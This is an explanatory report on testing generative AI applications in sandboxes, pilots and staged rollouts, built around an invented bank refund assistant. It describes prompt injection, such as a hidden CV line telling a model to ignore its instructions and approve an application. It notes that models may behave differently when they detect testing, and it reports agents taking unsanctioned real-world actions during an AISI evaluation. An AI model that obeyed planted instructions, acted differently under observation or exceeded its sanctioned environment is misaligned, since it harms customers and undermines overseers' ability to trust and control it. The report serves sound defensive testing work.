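# Testing generative AI in sandboxes and pilots before wide deployment

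## What sandboxes, pilots and staged rollouts are

Sandboxes, pilots and staged rollouts let an organisation try out generative AI (software that produces new text, images or code) on a small scale before relying on it widely. A sandbox is a test environment cut off from live systems, real customers and unprotected data. A pilot is limited use by real people on real work, for a fixed time and under observation. In a staged rollout, the organisation widens use in steps and uses the results of each step to decide whether to take the next. Generative AI fails in ways that its builders find hard to predict, so organisations try to find the failures while few people and little money are at risk.

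### From a language model to an application

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text. It repeatedly predicts the next token, a small piece of text, until the answer is complete. On its own, it takes in text and produces text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science for governments, distinguishes the model from the system, which combines one or more models with other components so that people can use it. The everyday word for such a system is "application", which covers the model and its instructions, documents, tools and filters.

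IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes the usual parts of these applications. A system prompt holds the standing instructions, such as the tone to take and the topics to avoid. An input filter screens what users type, and an output filter screens what the model produces before anyone sees it. Many applications also use retrieval, in which a search component finds relevant passages in the organisation's own documents and adds them to the model's input. The model can then use information that its training text could not have contained, such as this month's price list.

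A tool is a function in other software that the application can call, such as one that looks up an account or sends an email. The model writes a request in a set format, and ordinary code carries it out. An agent is an application that uses tools over several steps to reach a goal, with little or no human oversight. A chatbot with one tool differs from an agent only in degree, but Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) points out that a failing agent can do more harm than a system that only produces text, because people have fewer chances to step in.

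From here on, this report uses an invented example. A bank plans a customer-service assistant, called the refund assistant, to handle 100,000 conversations a month. It answers product questions, reads the customer's own account and issues refunds of up to $50. Suppose a customer writes that the bank has charged the same $35 fee twice. The input filter passes the message, and retrieval fetches the bank's fee policy. The model writes a request to see the account, and the bank's software returns the recent transactions. The model then writes a request for a $35 refund. Ordinary code checks that the amount is within the limit and pays it, and the output filter checks the reply. If retrieval had fetched last year's policy, or the model had mistaken two separate fees for one fee charged twice, the bank would have paid the refund wrongly even though every other part worked as designed.

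### What each setting exposes, and what it can reveal

A fourth setting is the live test, in which the application works on live systems and sends its output straight to a small number of real customers, while the organisation takes measurements it chose beforehand. Unlike in a cautious pilot, nobody reviews the output before it takes effect. In a pilot of the refund assistant, call-centre staff might read its drafts and issue the refunds themselves, whereas in a live test the application answers the customer and issues the refund directly.

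| Setting | Within reach of harm | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Artificial or masked data, copies of systems, testers | Failures that somebody thought to look for, including the effects of destructive attacks | What real people ask, and how staff treat the answers |
| Pilot | Real work and some real data, a small group of users | Unforeseen requests, gaps in the documents, whether people check the output | Rare failures, and the behaviour of the wider public |
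| Live test | Live accounts and money, a small share of customers | Faults in the connections to live systems, results compared with the existing process | Rare failures, heavy load |
| Staged rollout | A growing share of all customers and systems | Rare failures, strain under load, attackers whom a bigger target attracts | Whatever appears only at the next size up |

Exposure and information both increase down the table. Testers in a sandbox can spend a week trying to empty a fictitious account, which no bank would allow on a real one, but they can only try what they think of. IMDA recommends pilots with early users partly because realistic use reveals problems that prepared tests and deliberate attacks may not. Higher volume also reveals rarer faults. A fault that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 would appear about ten times a month with the refund assistant at full scale, while a pilot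 of 500 conversations would have roughly a 5% chance of showing it at all.

Real programmes mix these settings and use the names loosely. In September 2023 Harvard opened what it called an AI sandbox to an initial group of 50 faculty members. The tool gave them four commercial models behind one interface and kept their prompts from the models' suppliers, so they could enter more confidential material than they could in consumer chatbots. This data protection was a sandbox feature, but the programme was otherwise a pilot, because academics used the tool for their own teaching and research. Its findings were also typical of a pilot. Suppliers' usage limits forced a phased rollout, and some participants pointed out confident, plausible answers that were false.

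Organisations also don't always go through the settings in order. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025), a Singapore-led exercise, paired the deployers of 17 applications with outside testing firms. Nine of the applications were already in production, seven were in beta or with selected users, and one was still in testing. The organisations volunteered, so the figures don't describe companies in general, but they show that a first outside test can come after customers or staff have started using an application.

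### Where the practice comes from

Staged rollouts of AI are almost the same as canary releases, which companies that run large websites have long used. Engineers send a small share of traffic to a new version of the software and compare its error rate and speed with the old version's. They then either widen the share or perform a rollback, which returns users to the old version. These measures work badly for detecting an AI system's mistakes. Monitoring software can count the crashes and error codes from a broken web page within minutes, but a wrong answer about a bank fee looks like any other successful response. Somebody has to read the answers, or build a tool that can grade them, before a comparison of the two versions means much.

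The word "sandbox" has two meanings in AI testing. In computing it means isolation, and Bengio and colleagues use it for restricting an AI system's ability to affect the outside world directly, for example by limiting its internet access or its permission to change files. Financial regulators gave the word a second meaning in the mid-2010s. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened its regulatory sandbox in 2016 so that firms could try new products on real consumers, in limited numbers, for a limited time and under supervision. By the definitions above, a firm in that sandbox was running a live test. Regulators' AI programmes use the word in both senses, so a claim that an application "passed a sandbox" is hard to interpret without knowing whether real customers were involved.

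AI developers came to staged release by a third route. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but held back the full version out of concern that people would use it to mass-produce misleading or abusive material. It published the smallest of four versions first, two larger ones in May and August, and the largest in November, watching for misuse in between. The episode showed that a developer could treat release as a series of decisions. It is an imperfect model for a bank because OpenAI could not take back a version it had published. An organisation that runs its own rollout can roll it back, and much of the value of staging depends on that.

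### Why ordinary software testing is not enough

A conventional software test gives a program a fixed input and fails it if the output differs from the expected one. Testers call whatever decides between pass and fail the test oracle. The oracle is simple to write for a function that adds up a bill, but difficult in several ways for a language model.

A model can give different outputs for the same input because it normally picks each token with some element of chance, which a setting called temperature controls. At temperature zero, the model should always pick the most likely token, but its outputs can still vary, which *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) attributes to details of the software and hardware that run the model. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that over exact repeats at temperature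 zero, the share of distinct outputs was about 24% for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for the smaller llama3.1-8b. Slight changes to the input raised the shares to 57% and 27%, and at a temperature of 0.7 almost every run gave a new answer. Both are small models from 2024, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for current ones. They also count any change of wording as a difference, and the wording of the repeats at temperature zero overlapped heavily. A test that compares the refund assistant's outputs character by character can't distinguish a harmless rephrasing of an apology from a harmful change to a refund decision. Because outputs vary, a single pass is also weak evidence that the next run will pass.

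Inputs are as unpredictable as outputs. A refund form has an amount, a date and a list of reasons to choose from, but in a conversation a customer can tell a long story, switch languages, ask about two accounts at once or paste in an email from a shop. Slight rewording can change a model's answer, and Terragni (2026) argues in *From Untestable to Testable* that failures can be so sparse and subtle that real confidence may take millions of test inputs. That is too many to label by hand with the right answers. In many cases there is no single right answer, and labellers may disagree about what counts as correct.

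A language model can also treat the text it reads as instructions. Well-built conventional software keeps the commands it runs separate from the data it handles. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model can't do this, because it receives the organisation's instructions and a stranger's document as one run of text, from which it predicts the next token. In his example, a job candidate hides a line in a CV telling the recruitment system that scores it to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application, and the model may comply. This is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, and it is indirect when the attacker plants the text in something the model reads. If the refund assistant reads the description attached to a bank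 transfer, the sender can use that description to give the model instructions. Because of how the models work, David C sees a strong possibility that nobody will ever fully fix this vulnerability. Testers have to treat every document that reaches the model as a possible source of commands, which is unnecessary in ordinary tests of data fields.

Most organisations rent access to a model that another company runs. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes suppliers updating their models frequently, sometimes without a clear version number. A bank's assistant can therefore start to mishandle a case it used to get right, a fault known as a regression, even though the bank has changed nothing in its own code. Finding the cause is harder than in conventional software, where an engineer can usually trace a failing test to some lines of code. Terragni notes that the cause may instead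 lie among billions of learned numbers in a model trained on data that the organisation never saw.

Ordinary testing is still necessary, and IMDA treats it as a complement to the newer methods. The refund assistant's $50 limit is ordinary code, so an ordinary test can establish that a request for $50.01 fails every time. A sensible designer puts as many important guarantees as possible in that kind of code. Sandboxes and pilots then test the parts that depend on the model's output, such as the judgment of whether a customer deserves a refund.

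### Why testing the model alone is not enough

Developers test the safety of their models before release, but an organisation that deploys one, such as a bank, needs the whole application to be reliable. AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, draws this distinction and gives two reasons for it. First, the acceptable error rate depends on context, which testing the model alone cannot account for. The same rate of invented facts could be tolerable in a helpdesk for employees and unacceptable in a hospital. Second, an application connects the model to existing data, processes and systems, and each connection is another place where something can break.

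Both reasons apply to the refund assistant. A developer's tests might show that the model seldom helps with fraud and answers general banking questions well. They could not show whether the bank's search component returns the current fee policy, or whether the account tool ever opens the wrong customer's record, since neither exists outside the bank. A correct answer can also hide a fault. In an example from IMDA, an application answers correctly even though its retrieval step fetched irrelevant documents. It was right by luck or because of what the model had learned in training, and it may get the next question wrong. IMDA therefore combines output testing, which judges the application as a user would see it, with component testing, which examines its individual steps.

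The Singapore argument is partly self-interested, since one stated aim of the 2025 exercise was to lay the foundations of a market for outside testing. The exercise also started from the belief that applications must meet a higher standard than general-purpose models, so its results can't prove that belief. The argument still holds because it rests on facts about how applications are built that anyone can check. Model developers still need to do their own testing, because a bank has neither the skill nor the access to find out whether a model has dangerous abilities in, say, biology, and an application inherits many of its model's weaknesses.

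The gap between testing and real use is wider for agents, because an agent's behaviour depends on its tools and on the situations it encounters. Singapore AISI considers this behaviour difficult to predict from pre-deployment testing alone, and says deployers should decide how much autonomy to grant and under what conditions to extend or withdraw it. This is a reason to follow sandbox testing with pilots and staged rollouts. Each organisation also has to set its own required level of accuracy, which a supplier cannot do for it. IMDA notes that there is no universal baseline for all applications, since a medical diagnosis tool and a general enquiry service need different levels of accuracy.

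## Choosing the use case and setting failure limits before the test

A bank can derive the accuracy it requires from the harm it is prepared to accept. It first describes the use and lists the ways the application can fail, then ranks those failures by how severe they are and whether anyone can undo them. For each failure, it writes down a failure limit, which is the highest rate it will accept at a given stage, and a stopping rule, which states which observations end the test early. It should do all of this before anyone sees a result. An organisation with several possible uses can list and rank the failures of each before choosing which to test.

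### Listing and ranking the failures

The use case description should cover who will use the application, what it can read and change, and how much traffic it will handle. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS Response to Financial Conduct Authority Proposal for AI Live Testing* (2025) advises developers to identify early which quantities they want to track, because the validity of any measure depends heavily on the application.

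Published lists help with the second step. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, sorts failures into six categories, and each suggests something that could go wrong with the refund assistant:

- factual errors and omissions, such as quoting last year's fee
- harmful or out-of-scope advice, such as recommending an investment
- privacy and security failures, such as revealing another customer's balance
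- bias, such as giving vaguer answers to people who write poor English
- instability under change, such as mishandling disputes after the supplier updates the model
- adversarial misuse, such as paying a refund because of instructions hidden in a transfer description

Zhou derived the categories by grouping concerns from earlier research on language-model safety and regulated AI. They mostly cover what an application writes, but the refund assistant also takes actions. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) adds erroneous actions, unauthorised actions and disruption to connected systems, so the bank should also list duplicate refunds and payments to the wrong account.

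Before testing, nobody knows how likely each failure is, so the first ranking has to be based mainly on consequences. IMDA describes how Dayos, a business software company, did this for an agent that handles its internal IT requests. Dayos scored every type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether the action could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles the lowest-risk 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The case study reports the money saved but no error rates, so it doesn't show how well the method worked.

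It is harder than it seems to judge whether an error can be reversed. The bank can correct a wrongly refused refund in a minute, but only if the customer complains, and a customer who believes the refusal was correct won't. The bank cannot undo the disclosure of a customer's bank record.

*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) separates failures that can be given a defensible price from severe failures that cannot. For a failure with a price, such as a refund issued in error, the expected cost per request is the probability of the failure multiplied by the loss it causes. If one conversation in 200 ended in a wrong refund averaging $30, the cost would be 15 cents per conversation, or $15,000 a month at full volume, which the bank could compare with the staff time it saved. For severe failures, such as disclosing sensitive personal data, Abbas and colleagues set a maximum probability that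 applies regardless of any savings. They point out that adding a severity score to a sum of money gives a number with no meaningful unit.

### From tolerable harm to a failure limit

The basic calculation is a division:

highest acceptable rate = tolerable harms per month ÷ monthly volume

Suppose the bank decides that it could find and compensate ten customers a month who had received costly wrong advice, such as being wrongly told that a loan payment could wait. Ten divided by 100,000 monthly conversations gives a limit of 1 in 10,000. For less serious mistakes, the bank might decide that it could tolerate and correct 1,000 materially wrong answers a month, meaning answers that mislead a customer about a fee, a date or an entitlement. If each conversation contains one substantive answer, that gives a limit of 1%. The people who will be accountable for the harm should judge how many cases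 are tolerable, and dividing that number by the number of conversations gives testers a failure rate they can use.

The bank has to divide the ten cases by the volume at full scale. Dividing by the 500 conversations of a small pilot would give a limit of 2%, and an assistant that just met that limit would give costly wrong advice 2,000 times a month after launch. The limit also has to be recalculated when traffic changes. If volume doubled, the bank would need a limit of 1 in 20,000 to stay at ten cases.

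The unit in which a failure limit is expressed also needs to be chosen carefully. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) distinguishes between the probability of failure in a task or conversation, the rate of events per response, and expected severity. With 100,000 conversations a month and three substantive answers in each, a 1% error rate per answer would mean 3,000 wrong answers a month. If the errors were independent, about 3% of conversations would contain at least one.

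The refund assistant has three main limits:

| Limit | Failure | Highest acceptable rate | At full volume | What stops a pilot of 500 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Materially wrong answer | 1% of answers | 1,000 a month, at one answer per conversation | Ten wrong answers |
| B | Costly wrong advice | 1 in 10,000 conversations | 10 a month | One confirmed case |
| C | A route to another customer's record | None | None | One confirmed route |

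The stopping rules for A and B are set at results that would be unlikely if the assistant were exactly at its limit. At a 1% error rate, it would give about five wrong answers in 500 and would reach ten only about 3% of the time. At 1 in 10,000, it would have only the 5% chance mentioned earlier of producing even one case. If either rule is triggered, the assistant is probably worse than its limit, and the bank should return customers to the old process while it investigates. A test that triggers neither rule is much weaker evidence that the assistant meets its limits, because rare failures need far larger samples.

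Unlike the other limits, limit C can't be verified by counting failures. A fault that disclosed a record once in 100,000 conversations would have a 37% chance of going unnoticed for a month, and an attacker who found it could exploit it repeatedly. Permissions have to enforce this limit. The account tool should take the customer's identity from the login session, which the model can't alter, so that the database returns only that customer's records whatever the model requests. IMDA similarly advises blocking an agent's access to a tool in the software rather than instructing the model not to use it. Testers then check whether the block works.

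IMDA's starter kit calls non-negotiable limits "hard-gates" and allows no benchmark failures for illegal content or topics such as self-harm. It warns that an application that passes may still produce such content in unusual cases. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, uses both kinds of limit. IMDA describes its default pass mark as 95% safe responses across 1,600 prompts, which would allow 80 unsafe responses. However, a single failure on a high-stakes case requires investigation whatever the overall score. The prompts deliberately provoke the application, so a 95% score doesn't mean that 5% of ordinary conversations would go wrong.

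A bank might prefer to borrow ready-made limits, such as those in *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026). The paper proposes a maximum of 1 failure per 1,000 requests for critical decisions, 5 for customer-facing uses, 20 for internal tools and 100 for experiments. It weights failures by severity, counting a critical one three times. Bajaj sensibly wants organisations to assign each use to a class before they choose a model, as a business and legal decision. But the refund assistant could have 166 critical failures a month and still stay within its budget of 500 weighted failures. Separate limits prevent severe failures from using up an allowance meant for minor ones. Because the limits are fixed rates, ten times the traffic would also permit ten times the harm.

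An assistant that declined every question would satisfy limits A, B and C. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) notes that safety scores don't measure utility, so the bank also needs to set a minimum share of questions that the assistant must resolve.

### Why the limits have to come first

By the time a test produces results, an organisation has usually spent money and may have promised a launch date. So if an AI assistant gets 3% of answers wrong, someone will suggest that this error rate was acceptable all along.

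*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) is unusually open about basing its limits on observed results. It followed a marketing assistant through 38 test runs. Its rules promoted a version that met every pass mark, rejected one that fell below 70% of any pass mark, and held the rest for human review. The developers set the pass mark at 80% for both task success, which had been about 92–95% in earlier runs, and citing evidence, which had been 88–95%. Such margins are reasonable for detecting a badly broken version, and the rules did catch two, but they are much less informative about whether users can accept one task in five failing. For the evidence mark, Maiorano also gives the kind of reason a limit needs, which is that users expect sources for at least four claims in five.

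The definition of failure can change too. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compared models over 9,000 outputs each. GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time, while Gemma produced essentially none but failed to refuse in 14.14% of cases. The models' relative failure rates depended on the definition of failure, so anyone who chose it after seeing these figures could influence which model looked safer. For the refund assistant, the bank should decide before the test whether a correct answer that omits a deadline is "materially wrong", and give graders worked examples.

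IMDA recommends setting thresholds before testing to prevent "moving goalposts", but allows revisions afterwards. An organisation might tighten a limit because the harm turned out worse than expected, or relax it because a later check now catches the error. Such changes are sensible if the organisation records the old limit, the result and the reason for the change. IMDA also suggests that developers could base a threshold on a quick sample test where no reference point exists. A sample test can show whether a measure works at all, but this approach is riskier because the resulting threshold reflects how the application already performs.

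### The dispute over what is good enough

In April 2025 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked for views on AI Live Testing, its proposed programme for helping firms test AI in real markets. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) covers 67 responses, 15 of them from regulated firms, and takes no position of its own. Respondents said that deciding whether a model is ready is subjective. They asked whether 90% accuracy is enough or 95% is necessary, and whether an AI has to perform significantly better than a person or only as well.

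At 90% accuracy, the refund assistant would give 10,000 wrong answers a month, and at 95% it would give 5,000. Either number would break limit A. A single percentage also doesn't show which answers are wrong. Two assistants could both score 95%, even if one misstates branch opening hours and the other wrongly tells customers that they owe no overdraft fee. The five-point gap may itself be unreliable, since the Royal Statistical Society observes that developers rarely report the uncertainty around their performance figures. Respondents to the FCA also questioned whether a score from laboratory conditions holds up with real customers.

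There is a better argument for comparing the assistant with people. If call-centre staff give materially wrong answers 3% of the time and the assistant 2%, rejecting the assistant means 1,000 more wrong answers a month. IMDA considers it reasonable to expect an application that replaces human work to do at least as well as the people did. One firm told the FCA that in practice AI is expected to be perfect or nearly perfect, even where it exceeds what a person could reasonably achieve. Some respondents linked such caution to senior managers' fear of personal consequences. A manager may have to answer for the assistant's mistakes because introducing it, unlike keeping the old process, is a new decision.

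The bank still has good reasons to require the assistant to outperform staff. Different staff make different mistakes, whereas an assistant that misreads a fee rule may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. Anyone who discovers how to mislead it can do so repeatedly. Even if its average error rate equals that of staff, it may make fewer trivial errors and more costly ones. The staff error rate is also often unknown. To measure it, the bank would have to give staff and the assistant the same questions and have graders mark the answers without knowing which came from the assistant. It should also assess the whole human process, including the supervisor who catches a mistake before it reaches the customer.

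The human baseline is therefore most useful for limit A, because customers already receive wrong answers and would keep receiving them without the assistant. It helps much less with limit C, because an employee who opens the wrong record exposes one customer, while a flaw in the account tool could expose all of them. Many of the FCA's respondents wanted thresholds to depend on how critical the decision is and how independently the system acts. That seems like a good way to rank uses, but someone still has to set a numerical limit for each type of failure.

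IMDA's other comparators include similar applications and the previous version. Similar applications may all perform poorly, or their customers may ask easier questions. A new version can perform as well as the previous one and still fail to meet a limit, because the previous one never met it either.

### Which use to try first

Starting with the lowest-risk use limits the damage but also reduces what the organisation learns. Testing a tool that summarises internal meetings would show the bank whether staff check AI output and whether the supplier's service is dependable. It would show little about how AI handles angry customers, fraudsters or refunds. The Royal Statistical Society warns that people often assume competence in one skill carries over to another, and the bank could make that mistake if the meeting summariser succeeds.

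Public programmes often choose differently because they want knowledge that others can use. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* describes how the regulator selected 15 uses from 10 banks out of more than 40 submissions. It considered four factors, which were innovation, technical complexity, expected contribution to the industry and fair use of shared computing power, but not risk. This makes sense for a regulator with a contained environment and limited computing power, but the results can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary bank chatbot fails. A bank that copied these criteria would also find it harder to set failure limits, because a novel use has no similar application, and perhaps no human process, to compare it with.

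AI Verify Foundation and IMDA's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) also asks for something new, but admits only applications that are live or intended to go live. Participants publish how they decided which results were good or bad, but the results stay confidential. Other organisations can therefore learn how to set a threshold, but not how often applications meet it.

Many respondents to the FCA wanted it to prioritise systems that deal directly with consumers or make significant decisions about them. The regulator said it might admit more firms depending on how representative their uses were of UK financial services. Testing a representative use produces evidence that is more useful for later decisions, but it exposes real customers to more serious mistakes.

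A bank can reduce the risk of testing a representative use by removing some of the application's powers. Abbas and colleagues give the example of an assistant that may draft an explanation of a refund but may not issue the refund without a separate check. In such a pilot, the assistant would draft replies to real customers' questions using the bank's real documents, while staff approved each reply and made each payment. The bank would learn far more about limits A and B than it would from testing a meeting summariser. It would not learn how the assistant performs when nobody intervenes, and unless it keeps every draft that staff correct, its error figures will measure the combined performance of the staff and the assistant.

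## Building the test environment

In a sandbox, the assistant can keep all its powers because the money and customers are fictitious, whereas in a pilot where staff approve every reply, the bank limits harm by removing some of them. The bank must decide how closely each part of the sandbox should resemble the real system. A closer copy reveals more of the failures that would occur in service, but it usually costs more to build or brings the test nearer to real accounts.

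The refund tool illustrates this conflict between containment and realism. The simplest substitute answers "refund paid" to every request, which is safe but hides an important fault. Suppose the bank's real ledger, its record of every account's transactions, pays a $35 refund but the confirmation never arrives. The assistant treats the payment as failed, tries again and pays the customer twice. Testers would never see this with the simple substitute because it always confirms. Testing on the live ledger could reveal the fault, but it would spend real money and make customer records incorrect.

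The bank can avoid both problems with a dummy ledger, a separate copy of the ledger software that is filled with fictitious accounts and disconnected from the payment network. It keeps balances, enforces the $50 limit with the same code and can fail in the same ways as the real one. The bank has to make a similar choice for every other layer of the environment, and such a good copy won't always be worth building.

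### Customer data

HKMA describes four ways Hong Kong banks protected personal information, mainly in training data. These methods also work for test data. Suppose the real record shows that the bank charged Maria Keller, account 4417-2093, a $35 overdraft fee on 2 June.

| Technique | The record in the sandbox | What it protects | What realism it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking (hiding part of a value) | Mxxxx Kxxxxx, xxxx-2093, $35 on 2 June | The name and most of the account number | Different customers can look identical, and the assistant can't match a full name |
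| Tokenisation (swapping a value for a meaningless code) | N-8Q2, TKN-5R7W, $35 on 2 June | The real values, which sit in a separate vault | Codes don't look like names or account numbers, so greetings and format checks behave differently |
| Pseudonymisation (swapping in a realistic false identity) | Helen Brandt, 5820-1146, $35 on 2 June | The customer's apparent identity | Little, if the same false identity appears in every system |
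| Synthetic data (inventing the whole record) | Omar Reyes, 9034-5512, $35 on 9 June | Every real customer, provided the generator hasn't copied any | Oddities that nobody thought to invent |

Masking, tokenisation and pseudonymisation leave the fee and its date unchanged. Someone who knows a few of Keller's payments could still recognise her account, so replacing her name doesn't make the record anonymous. A program that masks only the name and account columns would also miss personal details in free text, such as a transfer description that reads "rent, and good luck with the operation".

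Synthetic data is the safest choice for the refund assistant, but it tends to leave out the irregularities of real accounts, such as fees that the bank reversed and charged again, or pairs of customers with the same name. Without such cases, the bank may not discover that its assistant mistakes two separate fees for one fee charged twice. Staff can find these patterns in old complaints and recreate them with invented people. HKMA suggests generating synthetic data with methods such as fixed rules, statistical simulation and language models. Rules seem best for the transactions, since the balances have to add up, and a language model seems best for the customers' messages.

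Invented records also make leaks easier to detect. The bank can put a unique phrase in each fictitious customer's file and run a text search for those phrases in the test conversations. If the phrase from Reyes's file appears in a conversation under Brandt's login, the assistant has broken limit C.

California requires this kind of separation. The California Department of General Services' *GenAI Proof of Concept (POC) and Minimum Viable Product (MVP)* (2025) applies to every entity in the state's executive branch. Agencies must run a proof of concept, which tests whether an idea is feasible, in a sandbox approved by the state's technology department, and may use only public data. They may not test it in a production environment, meaning the systems in everyday use. A minimum viable product, the first version complete enough to be useful, must be in an approved production environment, but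 staff must still test it in a test environment. At both stages, agencies must prepare any data the state provides, which includes scanning it for personal, health and federal tax information and blocking what they find.

Under this rule, a proof of concept of the refund assistant could answer questions using the published fee schedule, but it couldn't read a real account. That limit is sensible while nobody knows whether the idea works, but it postpones the harder questions about personal records to the next stage, when the agency has invested more. The rule doesn't specify how closely the test environment must resemble production, so an agency could comply while testing against very crude substitutes.

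### Identity and permissions

The sandbox needs its own logins, passwords and keys, none of which should work on a live system. The assistant should also have its own identity, separate from those of the testers and other software. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) recommends giving agents credentials that cover only a defined set of actions, and preventing them from widening their own permissions.

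The sandbox needs several customers, including a couple with a joint account and someone whose access the bank has withdrawn. Developers usually take the shortcut of using a single test customer and an account tool with an administrator's rights, because everything works. But that setup can't reveal a breach of limit C, since there is no other customer whose record the assistant could open. The sandbox should also run the production permission rules, with different credentials, because results from a test with simplified rules apply only to those rules.

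Testers' access should also be restricted. *Building a Secure AI Environment* (Rodriguez, Tiderman and Kock, 2025) describes how WestEd, an American non-profit, built an isolated AI workspace for its own staff. They reach it through virtual desktops, which run on a central server, and their access depends on their role. For example, researchers can use sensitive data and all the AI tools, while data analysts get project data and some of the tools. The plan took 13 weeks, including four to connect the models securely, with teams contributing 10–20 hours a week. A bank should probably allow longer, since WestEd's plan didn't include anything like a dummy ledger.

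### Fake, read-only and live tools

A fake tool imitates a real system, a read-only tool retrieves real information but can't change it, and a live tool can both retrieve and change real information. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) gives practical reasons against using live tools for large-scale tests. Live tools limit how many requests a tester can make and often have no separate test version, and tests that use them may accidentally change real customers' data.

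Read-only tools prevent wrong payments but not disclosures. A read-only account tool that opens the wrong record still exposes a real person's finances to the assistant. The bank could safely give the assistant read-only access to its public fee policy, which would also show whether retrieval works on the real documents. It needs fakes for accounts and refunds, at least until the live test.

The cheapest way to build a convincing fake tool is to have a second language model write its replies. The customer-support study did this for 281 tools from a production catalogue. Its software also checked that each request was valid, and it could simulate failures. The agents connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools, so they found and called the fake tools just as they would real ones. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which also covers customer-service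 agents, addresses consistency. A simulator that reports a balance of $200 should not report $900 two messages later, so the system gives it part of a starting record and rules for how the data may change during the conversation.

These methods avoid building a working copy of every system. They are less suitable for a ledger, because the tester needs to know exactly where the money went. If a language model generates the balances, an apparent error could come from either the assistant or the simulator.

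*ClawsBench* (2026) takes the more laborious approach of imitating five office services, including Gmail and Slack, each with its own database, so that an action changes what the agent sees next. The developers compared the imitations with recorded requests and replies from real accounts. They found and fixed 11 recurring types of bug and documented 65 quirks of the real interfaces. Even copies of widely used services with published documentation had these bugs, so a bank's first copy of an old internal ledger is unlikely to be accurate. The bank should compare its copy with the real ledger in the same way, using an account that it owns.

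*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found its largest prediction errors where the test environment matched production poorly. The researchers then improved the simulated tools and had a language model try to pick the real run from pairs of real and simulated runs. The judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time before the improvements and 49.5% afterwards, where 50% would mean it did no better than chance. The researchers had tuned both the simulator and the judge's instructions over eight rounds, and a simulated reply can look realistic while showing the wrong account balance. Still, the result suggests that testers can make a simulation look much more realistic without touching live systems, which matters partly because a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

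A dummy ledger can reveal some faults faster than the real one. Suppose the real ledger pays a refund but loses the confirmation once in 1,000 requests. A test of 500 refunds would have a 39% chance of including at least one such case. At 20,000 refunds a month, the fault would occur about 20 times, and an assistant that always tried again would pay twice each time. Testers can make the dummy ledger drop every tenth confirmation, which gives them 50 cases in 500 refunds. They should keep these runs separate from those used to estimate the ordinary error rate, because the fault is 100 times more common in them. Testers can also have a fictitious employee refund the fee while the assistant is still discussing it, which would be hard to arrange safely on live accounts.

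The sandbox should run the assistant's actual protective software. *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) presents a demonstration refund agent that resembles the bank's, with defences outside the model. In its example attack, a customer with a $149 order demands $10,000. One defence requires the agent to sign each change to the ledger with its own key, so that auditors can see which agent made it and detect later tampering, but a signature doesn't show that the refund was correct. Another defence is a filter that checks for suspicious phrases, but none of the phrases in the published code matches the example attack. The filter would let that message through, and a later check would have to stop the payment. The bank would learn about such a gap only if its sandbox ran the actual filter and not a stand-in that always blocks attacks.

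### Network access and code execution

The sandbox should block all outgoing connections except those on a short approved list. If a bank rents its model, the list has to include the supplier. The sandbox then still sends every test conversation outside the bank, which is another reason to use synthetic data.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, makes a similar separation in its testing software. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that the model runs outside the sandbox, and the software sends the actions the model requests into the sandbox. AISI considers three kinds of isolation separately: the tools a model can use, the computer on which its actions run and the network it can reach. An environment can restrict each of these to a different degree.

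Blocking internet access makes tests of the refund assistant only slightly less realistic, because the assistant doesn't need to browse. The effect would be much greater for an assistant that researches companies online. Testers could give it stored copies of web pages, but they wouldn't see how it handles a page that has changed, loads slowly or no longer exists.

The refund assistant doesn't need to write and run programs either, so the bank should leave that ability out. Saboo and Dong's agent needs it because it calculates the deductions from each refund by writing a short program. They run the program in a separate container with no network connection, 64 megabytes of memory and a tenth of a processor, and stop it after five seconds. The container also keeps the program away from the core of the host computer's operating system. AISI's toolkit offers containers for ordinary tests and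 virtual machines, which imitate a whole computer, for high-risk ones. Testers would miss faulty code if they replaced the program with a calculator that always returned the correct deduction. They would also miss calculations that run out of time in service if they ran the program on a powerful machine without limits.

### When agents reach beyond the environment

Capable agents sometimes act outside the environment that their testers intended. In a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation described in AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. It had deliberately given the agents internet access to make the test realistic, so they hadn't escaped. AISI had judged that risk acceptable for earlier models and acknowledged that it didn't revisit the judgment quickly enough as models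 improved. It now requires testers to justify internet access each time.

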